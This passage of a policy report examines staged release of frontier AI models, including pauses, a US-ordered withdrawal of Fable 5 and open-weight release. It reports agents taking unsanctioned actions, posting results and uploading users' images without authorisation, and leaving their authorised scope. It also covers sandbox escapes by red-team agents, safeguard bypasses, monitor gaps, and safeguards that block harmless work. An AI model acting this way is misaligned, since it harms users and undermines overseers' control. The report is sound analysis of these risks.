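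In the same announcement, Anthropic said it knew of no developer that yet had safeguards good enough for general release of such capabilities. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but with much stronger safeguards. The release is consistent with the statement if Anthropic settled for safeguards that also block a lot of harmless security work, as Fable 5's do. An outsider could not have predicted that compromise from the published plan.

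OpenAI divided access to GPT-6 Astra by function. On 1 September it rated the model Critical for hacking. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI limited the most advanced security work to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), the company released the model broadly two days later, with protections against hacking in place.

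OpenAI published more evidence for this release than it had for GPT-2. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters would have to catch the rest. In simulations based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol pursued planted targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. AISI's September simulation, based on a different incident, was much less reassuring. The public version has the cyber classifiers that AISI switched off, and a monitor that can pause a task and, in some products, ask the user to review it.

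OpenAI did not publish how it chose the testers. Fortune (2026) reports that the company sees defensive security as a critical source of revenue, so the organisations best placed to judge Astra may also be valuable customers. Likewise, three of Anthropic's launch partners sell access to its models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Recipients could then publish unflattering results without fear of losing that access. Assessing applicants would take time, which matters when defenders are racing attackers, but the board could approve categories such as water companies in advance.

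### Pauses and reversals

| What stopped | Trigger | Who decided | What came before resumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model, internal use, before July 2026 | Unsanctioned actions during long tasks | OpenAI | New tests, retraining and monitoring of whole tasks |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from 12 June | Report of a way round Fable 5's safeguards | US government | A new classifier and government approval |
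| Some OpenAI training for two weeks, and its largest run until 28 August | Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra | OpenAI | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI's frontier training and internal use, 20 September to 1 October | A research model reached the internet | OpenAI | Repairs after agents tested the barriers |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's planned October release | Poor results on staying within its authorised scope | OpenAI | No published condition |

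OpenAI paused the long-horizon model after cases like the disguised access token described in the previous section. It found that the model remembered instructions less well during long tasks, and trained it to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it until the user has reviewed it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged every miss to be low in severity. In one miss, the model ran a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop. Rating that attempt as low in severity was lenient, because the command failed only by luck, when it timed out.

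By 20 July the company had restored limited access and seen no serious problem for several weeks. But its repairs to the internal product did not cover the unmonitored research tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

The August pause reached further into research. OpenAI reports in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it first stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. On 7 August it also paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, so a company under commercial pressure has a reason to reduce monitoring later.

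OpenAI restarted its largest run ten days after announcing that it needed more evidence from smaller ones. It said the new requirements were in place but did not specify what result the smaller runs had to reach.

The September pause followed a configuration error that gave a research model limited internet access. Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to company statements quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and found no remaining route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A more difficult route may remain, and persistent agents might find it.

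The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in a pilot review, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The supervision may well be better now, but OpenAI did not need approval from anyone outside the company to resume training.

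OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra before its public release, which avoided disrupting customers. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that internal tests had found the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. AISI has since tested the hacking skill of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, but that test does not show whether OpenAI has fixed the scope problem.

### Fable 5: withdrawal by government order

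A US government directive led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its launch. The executive order of 2 June had not created a power to block releases, so the government used export controls. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the directive arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and barred access for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all customers.

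The directive did not give specific reasons. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes it to a report by Amazon researchers, who got the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found in its own tests that weaker public models could do the same. If that is right, the response was disproportionate to the danger. But Anthropic was judging a report about its own product, and the government has not explained its view.

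Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms in routine coding. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about ways round their safeguards, and staff and computing for joint research. It is unclear whether the government demanded these promises. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result "a fragile truce".

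The suspension shows that a company can withdraw a hosted model quickly. It also shows why it is useful to be able to withdraw access from one group of users or switch off one function, as California can now restrict part of a taxi fleet. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale for rating ways to bypass safeguards. The scale would consider how much capability a method adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. Agreed thresholds would let both sides know in advance what justifies a suspension.

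### What nobody can take back

A developer can't recall model weights once they have been published or leaked. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, ending the first stage before the company had planned. Glasswing's partners use Mythos Preview through hosted services, so Anthropic can cut off a partner that misuses it.

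Outputs can also spread after a developer withdraws them. OpenAI's long-horizon model was taking part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible when it posted its results on GitHub without authorisation. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but six later record-setting entries cited it. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 produced one of those entries during another company's evaluation. The copied idea was useful and harmless, but stolen data or attack code could spread in the same way.

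Some actions by agents are equally irreversible. ITWeb reports that OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. The company can ask a platform to delete an image, but cannot find everyone who saved it. Since July it has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which helps them limit the damage but does not undo it.

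### Publishing the weights

Supporters of open release argue that it lets more people benefit from a model and check it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* gives the example of multilingual models that people can adapt to languages with few written texts. Researchers can study an open model without accepting a company's terms, and users don't lose it overnight, as Fable 5's users did. Secrecy also offers only temporary protection. More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 by August 2019, before OpenAI published the largest version.

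But a delay can be valuable. Glasswing's partners had about two months to look for flaws before the public got Fable 5. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers would have had the same tool from the first day. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the safeguards, and the developer can't add a classifier to copies it does not control. After publication, the developer can't control who runs the model or where an agent built on it may act, and it can't supervise the agent or order it to stop.

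Open release is therefore reasonable when the model would do little harm with its safeguards removed. A developer could keep the model hosted for several months, test it without safeguards and publish the weights only if the results stayed below a fixed level of danger. Comparing it with the last open model would not be enough, because small increases in danger can add up over several releases. By this standard, GPT-2 was a good candidate for release, and Mythos 5 is not.

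### Gates and launch schedules

Critics of staged release argue that a stage without published conditions for moving to the next is only a launch schedule. They are largely right about decisions to widen access. OpenAI completed the staged release of GPT-2 despite mixed findings, and Anthropic never defined how close to zero the Chrome attack rate had to be. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI relied on the undefined standard of sufficiency in its *Preparedness Framework*. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told Nolan that gradual rollouts can expose the public to harmful behaviour before anyone has fully dealt with it.

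The reversals are evidence that developers do respond to bad results. A company that followed a fixed schedule would not have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra or held back its largest training run. Nobody outside the companies knows how bad a result has to be to change their plans.

Companies can reasonably object to publishing a fixed score, because models can become too capable for a test, as happened with Anthropic's, and developers may train for it. A company could instead publish the failure rate it will accept, name who decides, and let an outside body choose the test and keep it secret. If that body later adopts a harder test, the company should run it on the released version and narrow access if that version fails. Anthropic has published such a result for Opus 4.5, though only after newer models had replaced it.

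*Staged release* argues that gradual rollouts probably add little when each model is only slightly better than the last and the developer has tested it well. The post makes an exception for models whose advances could enable catastrophic misuse, and that exception now plausibly covers GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that learning from releases works best when they are frequent and each differs little from the last. The first stage should therefore be smaller after a large jump in capability.
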